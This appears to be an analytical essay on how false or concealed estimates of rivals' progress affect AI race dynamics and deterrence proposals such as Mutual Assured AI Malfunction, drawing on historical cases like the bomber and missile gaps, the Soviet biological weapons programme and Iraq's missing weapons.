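*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models states that choose between racing and pausing on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all economically relevant work. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses to make its system safe is slower but can still win. The preprint doesn't model false beliefs about who is ahead, but its formulas can be used to calculate what effect one could have. The following example assumes that a rival's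 victory is worth nothing to either state, and that a catastrophe is 1.5 times as bad as a safe win is good. With the paper's lower level of technological uncertainty and a true gap of 0.2 between the states, the front-runner pauses, the follower races, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%. If both believe a false report that they are level, both race and the chance rises to 15%.

As in the two-team example, the harm comes when the leader underestimates its lead. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that honest uncertainty about the gap would instead make a mutual pause easier to sustain, but they leave this for future work.

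### How well the assumptions hold

In most of these models, the race ends when one side wins, and the loser's project no longer matters. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games, played between 2020 and 2024, of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies. In these games, several teams often reached radically transformative AI at the same time. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous if the loser can also cause a disaster, because each side bears less of the harm from its own carelessness.

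Rivals can also agree to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a promise by AI companies to donate part of any enormous profits, and shows that it works like a reduction in enmity. In the two-team example, if the winner gives half to causes that both teams value as highly as their own profits, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If both teams know the true lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster then falls from 60% to 20%. If they believe the false report of a 0.05 lead, it falls only from 90% to 80%. Sharing makes the race safer in either case, but the false report now adds 60 percentage points of risk instead of 30.

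The assumption that teams are rational looks less reliable. In the model, when capabilities are public and the race is fully decisive, a follower takes more care the further behind it is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that players who fall behind take less care. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game in which a company advances 1 step per round by developing safely and 1.5 steps by developing unsafely, but each unsafe choice raises the chance that it loses everything at the end. If real decision-makers react like the players who fell behind, telling a government that it is far behind could make it reckless, whereas the model predicts that it would give up.

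The experiment doesn't refute the model, because risk in the experiment fell only on the company that took it, whereas a disaster in the model ruins everyone. The researchers also found the pattern by exploring their data and hadn't preregistered it as a prediction. States are even less like single players. Roussel and colleagues note that a governing party facing an election may put short-term decisions ahead of the country's long-term interest.

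The models also offer little evidence on whether a rival would believe a report. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix in advance what each state knows, and leave voluntary disclosure and spying to later research. In Intelligence Rising, players constantly tried to change what others knew. Espionage was widespread, and the theft of model weights (the files that contain a trained AI model) or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Deception was common even when players had agreed to slow down. Companies in the game stressed safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally, and governments tended to react late, responding to the effects of the previous generation of AI.

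This evidence comes from three facilitators' recollections, and the game's rules set up a race from the start. The games also had no comparison group of players with better information, so they can't show that poor information caused the bad outcomes. They do show that people in these roles readily think of lying, a possibility the models leave out.

A competitor that expects its rival to lie will discount the rival's claims about itself. It has less reason to discount an estimate from its own intelligence service or an independent evaluator, so an honest mistake by either could speed up a race more than the rival's boasts would.

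## Bluff, concealment and deterrence

A government that discounts whatever its rival says will also discount true warnings. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders paid little attention because they knew Russia had reason to say this whether or not it was willing to fight. Their secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", but Russia did go to war. James Fearon uses the episode in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to help explain how governments can end up in wars that a settlement would have prevented.

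### Why states miss bargains they would both prefer

Fearon imagines two players dividing $100. If they can't agree on a split, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each player, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Even the winner loses something in a war, so such splits exist whenever both sides judge the odds correctly, don't enjoy gambling, and can divide the prize or compensate each other.

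False beliefs can make every split unacceptable to at least one side. If each side is certain of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, and no division of $100 gives both that much. In this example, agreement becomes impossible once each side puts its chance of winning above 70%.

The players could solve this by comparing what they know, but each has a reason to misrepresent it. A player with an even chance of winning can get at most about $70, because the other can expect $30 by fighting. If the first player convinced the other that its chance was 80%, the other would expect nothing from a fight and might concede almost everything. The other player knows this and ignores the claim, just as the agency in the cheap-talk example ignored exact figures, so a player whose chance really is 80% isn't believed either.

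States also conceal strength because proving it would help the enemy prepare. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Fearon thinks Japan might have shared this knowledge if doing so could have won concessions. But a bare announcement would have sounded like a bluff, and detailed proof could have spoiled Japan's plans.

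A state's claim is more believable if the state backs it with an action that a weaker or less determined state would be unwilling to take. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public commitments that a leader would be punished at home for breaking. These signals can increase the risk of war, since a government that has mobilised finds it harder to back down.

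### Looking strong, weak or unclear

A state that wants to win concessions or deter an attack gains by looking stronger than it is. It can do this without saying anything false. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls that the Soviet Navy crowded missiles, guns and antennae onto its ships' upper decks, while American ships kept their missiles in silos inside the hull. The American technology was far superior, but the Soviet ships looked more formidable.

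A state that expects to fight may prefer to look weak. In November 1950 American commanders in Korea believed that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced over 440,000 United Nations troops. China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, hiding them from aircraft by day. General MacArthur attacked on 24 November, and a Chinese counter-attack defeated his offensive. It seems odd that China hid an army that might have deterred the Americans, if it wanted to keep them away from its border.

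*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) explains why a strong state may hide its strength. A strong state gets better terms if its opponent knows that it is strong, but does better in war if its opponent hasn't prepared for a strong enemy. For illustration, suppose an opponent can mobilise extra forces at a cost of 10% of the prize. This would cut a weak state's chance of victory from 30% to 25%, and a strong state's from 70% to 50%. Mobilising is worth the cost only against a strong state, and an opponent that is unsure will mobilise if it thinks the chance of facing one is above a third. A strong state that makes tough demands reveals its strength, which lowers its chance of winning by 20 points if war follows. It will therefore sometimes make the modest demands of a weak state and accept a worse deal to keep the advantage of surprise.

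The absence of military preparations therefore does not prove weakness. It is less certain that this is what happened in Korea. Slantchev acknowledges that some historians think China wanted the war, in which case it had no reason to deter the Americans, but he rejects that view.

Other states try to keep their rivals guessing. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a small power that may or may not have advanced weapons and a big power that must decide whether to attack it. The big power may be a hawk that would always attack, a dove that never would, or an opportunist that would attack if it knew the small power was unarmed. If inspections always reveal the truth, an unarmed small power is exposed to opportunists and has a strong reason to arm. Without inspections, doubt about its weapons gives it some protection, so it may choose not to arm.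 The big power can therefore be better off without inspections, even if they are perfectly accurate and cost almost nothing.

A state that has the weapons may also keep quiet. In the model, the big power might take disclosure as a sign that the regime would share weapons with terrorists, and attack for that reason. Silence therefore doesn't show that a state is unarmed, and the unraveling that exposes silent developers in simpler models doesn't occur. Baliga and Sjöström cite Israel's refusal to confirm its nuclear weapons as a way of deterring enemies without inviting sanctions or an arms race. Iraq, which had no weapons of mass destruction by the late 1990s, appears to have used the same uncertainty to protect itself.

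Ambiguity has drawbacks for both sides. Some opportunists attack a state they wrongly guess is unarmed. If weapons are so expensive that the small power wouldn't build them anyway, the big power gains nothing by tolerating secrecy.

### When a secret capability is worth revealing

Some military capabilities work only while the other side doesn't understand them. In the 1960s the United States was very successful at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover some of the ability. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, describe the resulting dilemma. A state can't deter anyone with a capability it keeps hidden, but if it demonstrates the capability, it may soon stop working. Claiming to have it reveals little, but the rival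 probably won't believe the claim.

Some analysts advise governments deciding whether to reveal a secret military capability to consider how hard it would be to replace and how easily a rival could counter it. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military command systems. The Soviets could have repaired the weaknesses fairly easily, so it made sense to keep the programme secret. But in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Washington revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence radio traffic. It had other ways of listening, and changing the Soviet communications system would have been slow and expensive. The revelation exposed Soviet lies about the incident with little military loss. Green and Long argue similarly in *Conceal or Reveal* that, in long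 peacetime rivalries, states are more likely to signal a secret capability if they could duplicate it and doubt that the adversary can respond.

A state can sometimes reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding them false technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. A government with an AI system that was good at hacking might similarly show a rival that the system could break into a well-defended test network, without disclosing the flaws it used. The rival would still have to decide whether the network was as well defended as it looked.

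### When a preventive attack pays

Weapons can deter an attack once a state has them, but building them can invite one. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a nation facing one adversary that is inclined to attack if the nation is weak and another that is inclined to attack if the nation is developing a strong military. The nation's best choice can be to stay ambiguous about its capacity, depending on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

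A *preventive attack* is one that a state makes now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Suppose that a rival's technological breakthrough would cause a state a loss of 100, and that an attack would cause it a loss of 20 and would certainly prevent the breakthrough. If the probability of the breakthrough is p, the state loses 100p on average by waiting, so it loses less by attacking when p is above 20%. If it estimates p at 10%, it expects to lose 10 by waiting and holds back. If a report then raises the estimate to 30%, it expects to lose 30 by waiting and attacks.

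If that report was false and the true probability was still 10%, the state has paid 20 to avoid an expected loss of 10. The opposite error is just as costly here, because a state that believes 10% when the truth is 30% accepts an expected loss of 30 that it could have avoided for 20.

The 20% threshold depends on several simplifications. The table below shows what happens if one of them changes at a time.

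| Change to the example | Attack pays if the breakthrough is more likely than |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| The attack works only half the time | 40% |
| Retaliation adds 30 to the cost of attacking | 50% |
| The attack only delays the breakthrough and prevents a quarter of the loss | 80% |
| The breakthrough would cost 1,000 | 2% |

Leaders who believe that a breakthrough threatens their country's survival may therefore need very little evidence to act. With a loss of 1,000, a report that raises their estimate from 1% to 3% is enough, and no intelligence service can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance.

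The example also assumes that the state must decide today. Suppose the breakthrough has a 30% probability, and the state could learn for certain whether it was coming and still attack afterwards. It would then have to attack only 30% of the time, with an average loss of 6. States feel pressure to attack at once partly because they fear losing the chance if they wait.

Finally, the example leaves out bargaining. An attack would hurt both sides, so both might prefer a deal in which the rival gives up the project. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that secrecy adds to the danger of war, but that commitment is the larger problem, because a state may sincerely promise to stop and still have good reason to start again once the danger of attack has passed.

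### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to keep states from seeking dominance through AI, and calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state would hold back from building superintelligence for itself because it would expect rivals to sabotage the project before it was finished. The rivals could begin with espionage and covert tampering, such as spoiling a training run, and escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.

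The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which states threaten to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, states instead threaten to disrupt a rival's AI project because of what the project might produce, so they have to act on estimates of the rival's progress.

For this to work, each side must be able to distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary AI service. The clearest warning sign that Hendrycks and colleagues offer is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. Each side must also know that the other is able and willing to sabotage, and must not mistake a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. It also has to know whether its rival is fortifying its data centres, since Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of fortification could cause alarm.

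Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with secrecy, because much of that readiness would consist of undisclosed software flaws and recruited insiders. A state that proved it had such access would probably lose it, as Green and Long's argument implies. They also note that training runs often turn out unpredictably, which makes sabotage harder to detect. This unpredictability could also lead a state to blame a rival for an ordinary failure.

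Under MAIM, a state can expect sabotage "if *any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so the most alarmed rival decides whether sabotage happens. If three rivals each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a harmless project is dangerous, there is about a 27% chance that at least one of them will.

### Can rivals see enough?

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China can observe each other well enough for deterrence to work. New algorithms may matter as much as chips, computing power and data centres, but they are harder to see. He points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model used much less infrastructure than comparable American models and surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. Research also takes place at many sites, and progress may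 come faster than intelligence services can report it. Spying can raise tensions, because an agency that learns how far a rival has got may also steal what it needs to catch up.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, focuses on the red line, the point at which sabotage should begin. AI systems take over research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when a rival crosses it. A model built for ordinary programming may also be good at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict their own models' abilities, and a foreign government would have to judge them from outside.

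MIRI also argues that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs inspections, or something equally informative, to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI adds that sabotage may only delay a project. It cites an estimate that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. As of April 2025, MIRI did not see states threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, apart from export controls. This is some evidence against Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that MAIM already describes relations between AI powers, although they could answer that no project had yet advanced far enough to provoke an attack.

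Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years, long enough for rivals to respond. They also argue that red lines needn't be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested where the limit is. A state could also use early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it was going too far.

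As MAIM's defenders say, states would fear a rival's breakthrough even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But clearer threats don't correct a mistaken estimate of the rival's progress, so the observability objection still counts against the claim that MAIM makes the situation more stable. The comparison with cyberattacks is also imperfect, because a state in an AI race might not know whether its rival had crossed the line. Everyone would notice if the power grid failed, even if they were unsure how the United States would respond.

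### How false estimates of progress defeat deterrence

If a state overestimates a rival's progress, it may sabotage a project that posed no unusual threat. Arnold gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. A state could also make this mistake without the rival lying, for example if its intelligence service believed a foreign company that exaggerated its model's abilities to attract investors.

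Deterrence can break down even if both sides only suspect such errors. A state that thinks its rival overestimates its progress may expect an attack and strike first. The rival can reason the same way. Honest developers would also have less reason to hold back, because restraint would no longer protect them from sabotage.

If a state underestimates a rival's progress, the rival may finish its project before anyone tries to stop it. Arnold expects states to spread disinformation that makes them look far from superintelligence, since this makes sabotage less likely. By Fearon's reasoning, a state's mere statements that it is far from superintelligence would then carry no information. Supporting a low estimate of its progress would require evidence that is harder to fake than a low test score.

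A state that overstates its ability to sabotage a rival's project may deter the rival for a while, but the threat stops working if the rival calls the bluff. If the state instead hides this ability too well, the rival may go ahead with the project and suffer an attack that a credible warning would have prevented.

### Signalling restraint

Promising not to build superintelligence is as easy for a state that intends to race as for one that doesn't. Hendrycks and Khoja apply this reasoning to intentions as well as capabilities. They say American promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

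By Fearon's standard, a signal of restraint is credible only if a racing state would lose more by sending it than a restrained state would. Leaving data centres exposed to attack might qualify. Suppose a rival offers to call off sabotage if a state agrees not to fortify its data centres, and the offer is worth 20 to that state. A state that runs only commercial services might value fortification at 5 and would accept, while one that plans to race might value it at 40 and would refuse. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend formal understandings against fortification, though mainly to keep both sides vulnerable, and also suggest inspections and joint off-switches.

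An exposed data centre is still weak evidence of what happens inside it. The computers that serve customers today could run AI research next month, and a state might have a second project elsewhere. Inspections would reveal more, but they could show a rival what to steal or sabotage. The problem that Baliga and Sjöström describe could arise here too. If inspectors confirm that a country is behind, its rival can't credibly promise not to exploit that weakness, so a weak country may prefer to leave others uncertain about its capabilities.

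Restraint is easier to demonstrate when it concerns something large and slow to change. MIRI suggests setting the red line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily than a model's abilities, and breaking an agreement would take longer. States would also have to give up or postpone some useful AI, which would make their restraint more convincing but also make them less likely to show it.

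## Weapons estimates that misled governments

Between the 1950s and 2003, American intelligence agencies overestimated Soviet bomber and missile forces and Iraqi weapons, and badly underestimated a Soviet biological weapons programme. Photographs, defectors and, in Iraq, an occupying army later showed how wrong these estimates were. Declassified papers show what presidents had read before the errors were known.

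### The bomber gap

At the Soviet Aviation Day display in July 1955, ten new Bison heavy bombers flew past the reviewing stand, turned round out of sight and came back with eight more, so Western observers thought they had seen 28. The Bison seemed nearly as capable as the American B-52. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, analysts later blamed the deception at the display for the "bomber gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range bombers.

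The 1955 flypast only partly explains why American agencies overestimated the Soviet bomber force. Raymond Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, reports that between 1955 and 1957 the agencies projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 fitted out as tankers. The tanker estimate was even further off. In 1954 the agencies expected 850 tankers by 1959, although the Soviet air force had no experience of refuelling in flight. It acquired about 70. Garthoff attributes the bomber error to thin information and mistaken assumptions about what the Soviet military would need. Similar assumptions probably explain the tanker error, since that estimate was made a year before the flypast.

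The US Air Force, which wanted more B-52s, supplied the projections, and the other agencies at first accepted them. In 1956 Congress voted the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. The Air Force therefore gained from the error, but that doesn't show that its officers disbelieved their own figures.

The correction began with the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. It made eight flights behind the Iron Curtain in three weeks of June and July 1956. At the time, the Air Force was claiming that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bison bombers. According to the C&E Museum's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, the photographs showed no Bisons at nine bomber bases, and the White House could then refuse requests for extra B-52s.

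The agencies took longer to lower their forecasts. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written for the White House staff by the president's son and aide, compares the estimates from 1957 and 1958. In 1957 the agencies still expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers by 1960. A year later they expected 100 to 200. Photographs of airfields could show how few bombers there were, but not how many the factories would build in the next three years. The agencies cut the forecast once they concluded that Moscow had probably given up on a rapid build-up with its existing models.

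The United States eventually built nearly 750 B-52s and over 2,000 of the smaller B-47s. The supposed gap may have enlarged these fleets or sped up their production, but it didn't start them, because the B-47 had entered service four years before the Moscow display.

### The missile gap

Until early 1957, American agencies expected the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) to be ready in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The estimates that followed, which Garthoff calls "somewhat panicked", allowed for as many as 500 missiles by 1961 or 1962.

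The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the alarm by falsely announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a CIA history, records that the agency's analysts accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June. This is unusually direct evidence of a boast affecting an intelligence assessment. But the claim didn't determine the forecasts. In the next major estimate, analysts based the low figures on the output of one missile factory and the high figures on two.

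The table shows how many ICBM launchers each agency expected the Soviet Union to have in mid-1963. The true number was 91.

| Estimate issued | CIA director or majority | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | Low end of the majority's range |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | About 250 | Agreed with the majority |

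The agencies disagreed almost as much about how many launchers the Soviet Union already had. In June 1961 it had four, but the Air Force believed it had at least 120, the majority said 50 to 100, and the Army and Navy said "a few".

These differences match the services' interests. The Air Force would operate most of the American missiles built in response, and the Army and Navy competed with it for money. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that each service took positions in line with its belief that the projections would affect its share of the defence budget. But a service's interest is a poor guide to whether its estimate was right, since the Army and Navy also had a motive and came closest to the truth. Nor does interest explain the State Department's estimate, which was nearly as high as the Air Force's although the department had no missiles to buy.

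All the agencies were short of direct evidence. The CIA (1961) explained in an annex on its methods that it could base bomber estimates on good information about production and existing units, but that its missile estimates relied much more on indirect evidence and on what it knew of Soviet military thinking. In 1960 the agencies tried to infer how many missiles the Soviet Union would build by calculating how many it would need to destroy American bomber bases, but the results varied too widely to use.

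Several findings suggested that the Soviet missile programme was small. A panel of outside experts had expected 30 to 40 test launches by the summer of 1959 but learned of only 25, so it abandoned the earlier idea of a crash programme. In April 1960 an interagency group finished reviewing about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the known test range. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, calculated that a force of the projected size would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them.

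The Air Force replied that the United States was looking in the wrong places. It had a long list of suspected sites, but shared it only after an interagency committee, chaired by an Air Force colonel, demanded it. The Army's intelligence chief disagreed in a dissent printed in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. He argued that the lack of visible deployment was itself significant, and that dismissing it led to overestimates. He was right, but nobody could have proved it in August 1960 because U-2s had photographed only part of the Soviet Union.

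By then the missile estimates had become a campaign issue. In 1959 a secretary of defence had told Congress that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor said in January 1960 that there was no gap, because analysts now estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union intended to build instead of how many it could build. Senators questioned the CIA director, Allen Dulles, for hours about the change, and one of them, Stuart Symington, accused the administration of manipulating intelligence. They distrusted the new, lower forecast, although it was more accurate than the old one.

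John F. Kennedy attacked the Republicans over the missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign and continued after Dulles briefed him in July. Some historians suspect he knew the gap was false, but this is doubtful. About a week after the briefing, Dulles endorsed a forecast of 400 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, so Kennedy would not have learned that the gap was imaginary from an accurate account of what the CIA believed. Eisenhower distrusted the high figures but wouldn't explain why in public for fear of exposing the U-2 flights.

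### How satellites closed the gap

The evidence that settled the matter might have come sooner, but Eisenhower had halted U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months, partly because of Soviet protests. Francis Gary Powers's route on 1 May 1960 included two suspected missile complexes that did exist, but Soviet forces shot him down before he reached them, and the flights ended.

In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined, but its early pictures were too coarse to settle the dispute over the missile gap. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, said that the gap was a hoax by Khrushchev and that the Soviet ICBM force barely existed. Analysts also had clearer satellite pictures that summer, which showed that many suspected sites contained no missiles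 and that others were still under construction.

*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an estimate published by the Office of the Historian, cut the agencies' figure for current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers. The agencies concluded that Moscow had decided in about 1958 to deploy few of its cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model. They had mistakenly taken continued testing as a sign that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile widely. They also confirmed their earlier estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. Khrushchev had a large missile force, but most of it couldn't reach the United States.

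The Air Force still dissented, putting Soviet strength in mid-1961 at about 50 launchers, twice the top of the majority's range. Its persistence suggests bias, perhaps strong bias, but the declassified record doesn't establish that Air Force officers knew their figures were wrong. Khrushchev's claims count as misreporting because he knew his figures were wrong.

### How much of the missile build-up the error caused

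After Sputnik, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird. It deployed its first ICBMs in 1959, and by the time the agencies corrected their estimate it already had more of them than the Soviet Union. It kept building until it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 Polaris missiles in submarines. The Soviet ICBM force levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965.

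Most of the American force therefore entered service after the government knew that the gap did not exist. Weapons and Warfare describes a 1967 speech in which Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, explained why. He said the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many, so the United States insured itself against that possibility. That reasoning would have supported a large programme even if every estimate of current Soviet strength had been correct.

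Other pressures also favored the build-up. Kennedy had promised to close the gap, contractors and bases had a stake in continuing, and according to the military writer John Gresham, the head of the bomber and missile command was pressing for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times what the country built. The error probably made the build-up faster, and it may have set expectations that were politically difficult to lower. But it can't fully explain the build-up, because Eisenhower had approved the main missiles before the campaign, and any American government of the time would have wanted them.

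The agencies then made the opposite mistake. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that in the 1960s they tended to underestimate how far Moscow would go to match American deployments. The Soviet ICBM force reached 1,450 in 1971, five years later than the Air Force had predicted. Garthoff criticises American estimators for rarely considering that Soviet plans might respond to American ones. If the false gap enlarged the American force, it may have helped to bring about the Soviet force that estimators had wrongly predicted. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to build, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

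Khrushchev's bluffing brought him about four years of prestige and some leverage over Berlin, although not enough to get the settlement he wanted. It also gave his opponents in Washington a reason to outbuild him. After American officials said publicly in October 1961 that the United States had the larger force, he was in a weaker position than if he had never boasted.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

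Khrushchev wanted Americans to believe in Soviet missiles that didn't exist. His successors had to hide their biological weapons, because they had promised not to have any. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, and the Soviet Union was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official records. The convention does not provide for inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action.

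The Soviet leadership decided to expand its biological weapons programme at about the time the country joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that officially developed vaccines and other medical products. It did make some, which helped disguise the weapons work. The tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, so a Biopreparat factory would look like an ordinary drug plant in a satellite photograph. Managers gave staff cover stories, and many employees knew only the part of the programme they worked on. Biopreparat and the defence ministry's own laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people, while Soviet diplomats falsely assured other governments that the country was complying.

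Some Soviet officials may have believed that the United States was cheating too. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. Garthoff has argued elsewhere that American double agents fed Soviet intelligence a false story that the weapons program was continuing in secret. If so, an American deception helped Soviet officials justify a real violation, but there is little evidence that it influenced the leadership.

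In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax, and at least 66 were killed. When reports reached the West and the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet government said that people had eaten contaminated meat. The lie was believable because anthrax occurs in livestock in that region and eating infected meat causes the intestinal form of the disease. The KGB had also removed hospital records. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city, but some respected outside scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible.

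In 1981 the US government accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for use in South-East Asia. Its main physical evidence was a yellow residue on leaves. Meselson and others showed that the samples they examined consisted largely of bee droppings, and many scientists became more sceptical of American claims about Soviet biological weapons, including the accurate ones.

Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk had secretly kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies, which showed that victims had inhaled the bacteria. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak, acknowledged that the military was responsible. Meselson then led a team that interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), reported that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip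 running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city, and that animals had died in villages further along the same line. That line matched the wind direction on 2 April 1979, and contaminated meat would not have spread the disease in that pattern.

The outbreak showed that a military site had handled anthrax in a form people could inhale, but it revealed little about the size of the programme. Western governments began to understand that only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a network of institutes working on plague and other diseases, including strains that antibiotics couldn't treat. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of this. He also described a plant in Kazakhstan that could make hundreds of tonnes of anthrax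 agent in wartime. The two men's accounts agreed on the main points, and Western visitors later saw equipment consistent with them, though defectors have reasons to exaggerate and specialists doubt some of Alibek's claims about engineered viruses.

Margaret Thatcher and George Bush raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev because they didn't want to endanger his reforms. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts denied everything and obstructed them, but the experts saw enough to conclude that Pasechnik was right. In 1992 Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive work, and Russia agreed with the United States and Britain on further visits. The arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

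The Soviet military gained almost two decades of work without sanctions or serious scrutiny. It is harder to judge how the other side would have acted on accurate information. The US Senate might not have approved the convention in December 1974. But the quiet reaction to Pasechnik suggests that a government can put other aims ahead of responding to even good evidence of a violation. The secrecy also hurt Moscow, because a weapon can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it.

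### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002, just before Congress voted on whether to authorise war, American intelligence agencies completed an estimate of Iraq's weapons in under three weeks. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American team of more than a thousand people, searched the country, read captured documents and questioned officials. It published its main findings in 2004.

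| Subject | US estimate, October 2002 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Production resumed; probably 100 to 500 tonnes of agent in stock | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; no credible sign of renewed production |
| Biological weapons | Active programme, larger than before the 1991 Gulf War, with mobile factories | No stocks or mobile factories; Iraq had given up its programme by the mid-1990s |
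| Nuclear weapons | Programme restarted; a bomb probably within the decade | Programme ended in 1991; no organised effort to restart it |
| Missiles | Some with ranges above the UN limit of 150 km | Iraq was developing missiles that broke the limit |

The searchers found some chemical shells from before 1991, but these were not evidence of a current programme. They also concluded that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, hoped to resume some weapons work once UN sanctions ended. The agencies were therefore right about the missiles and partly right about his ambitions, but almost entirely wrong about what other weapons he had.

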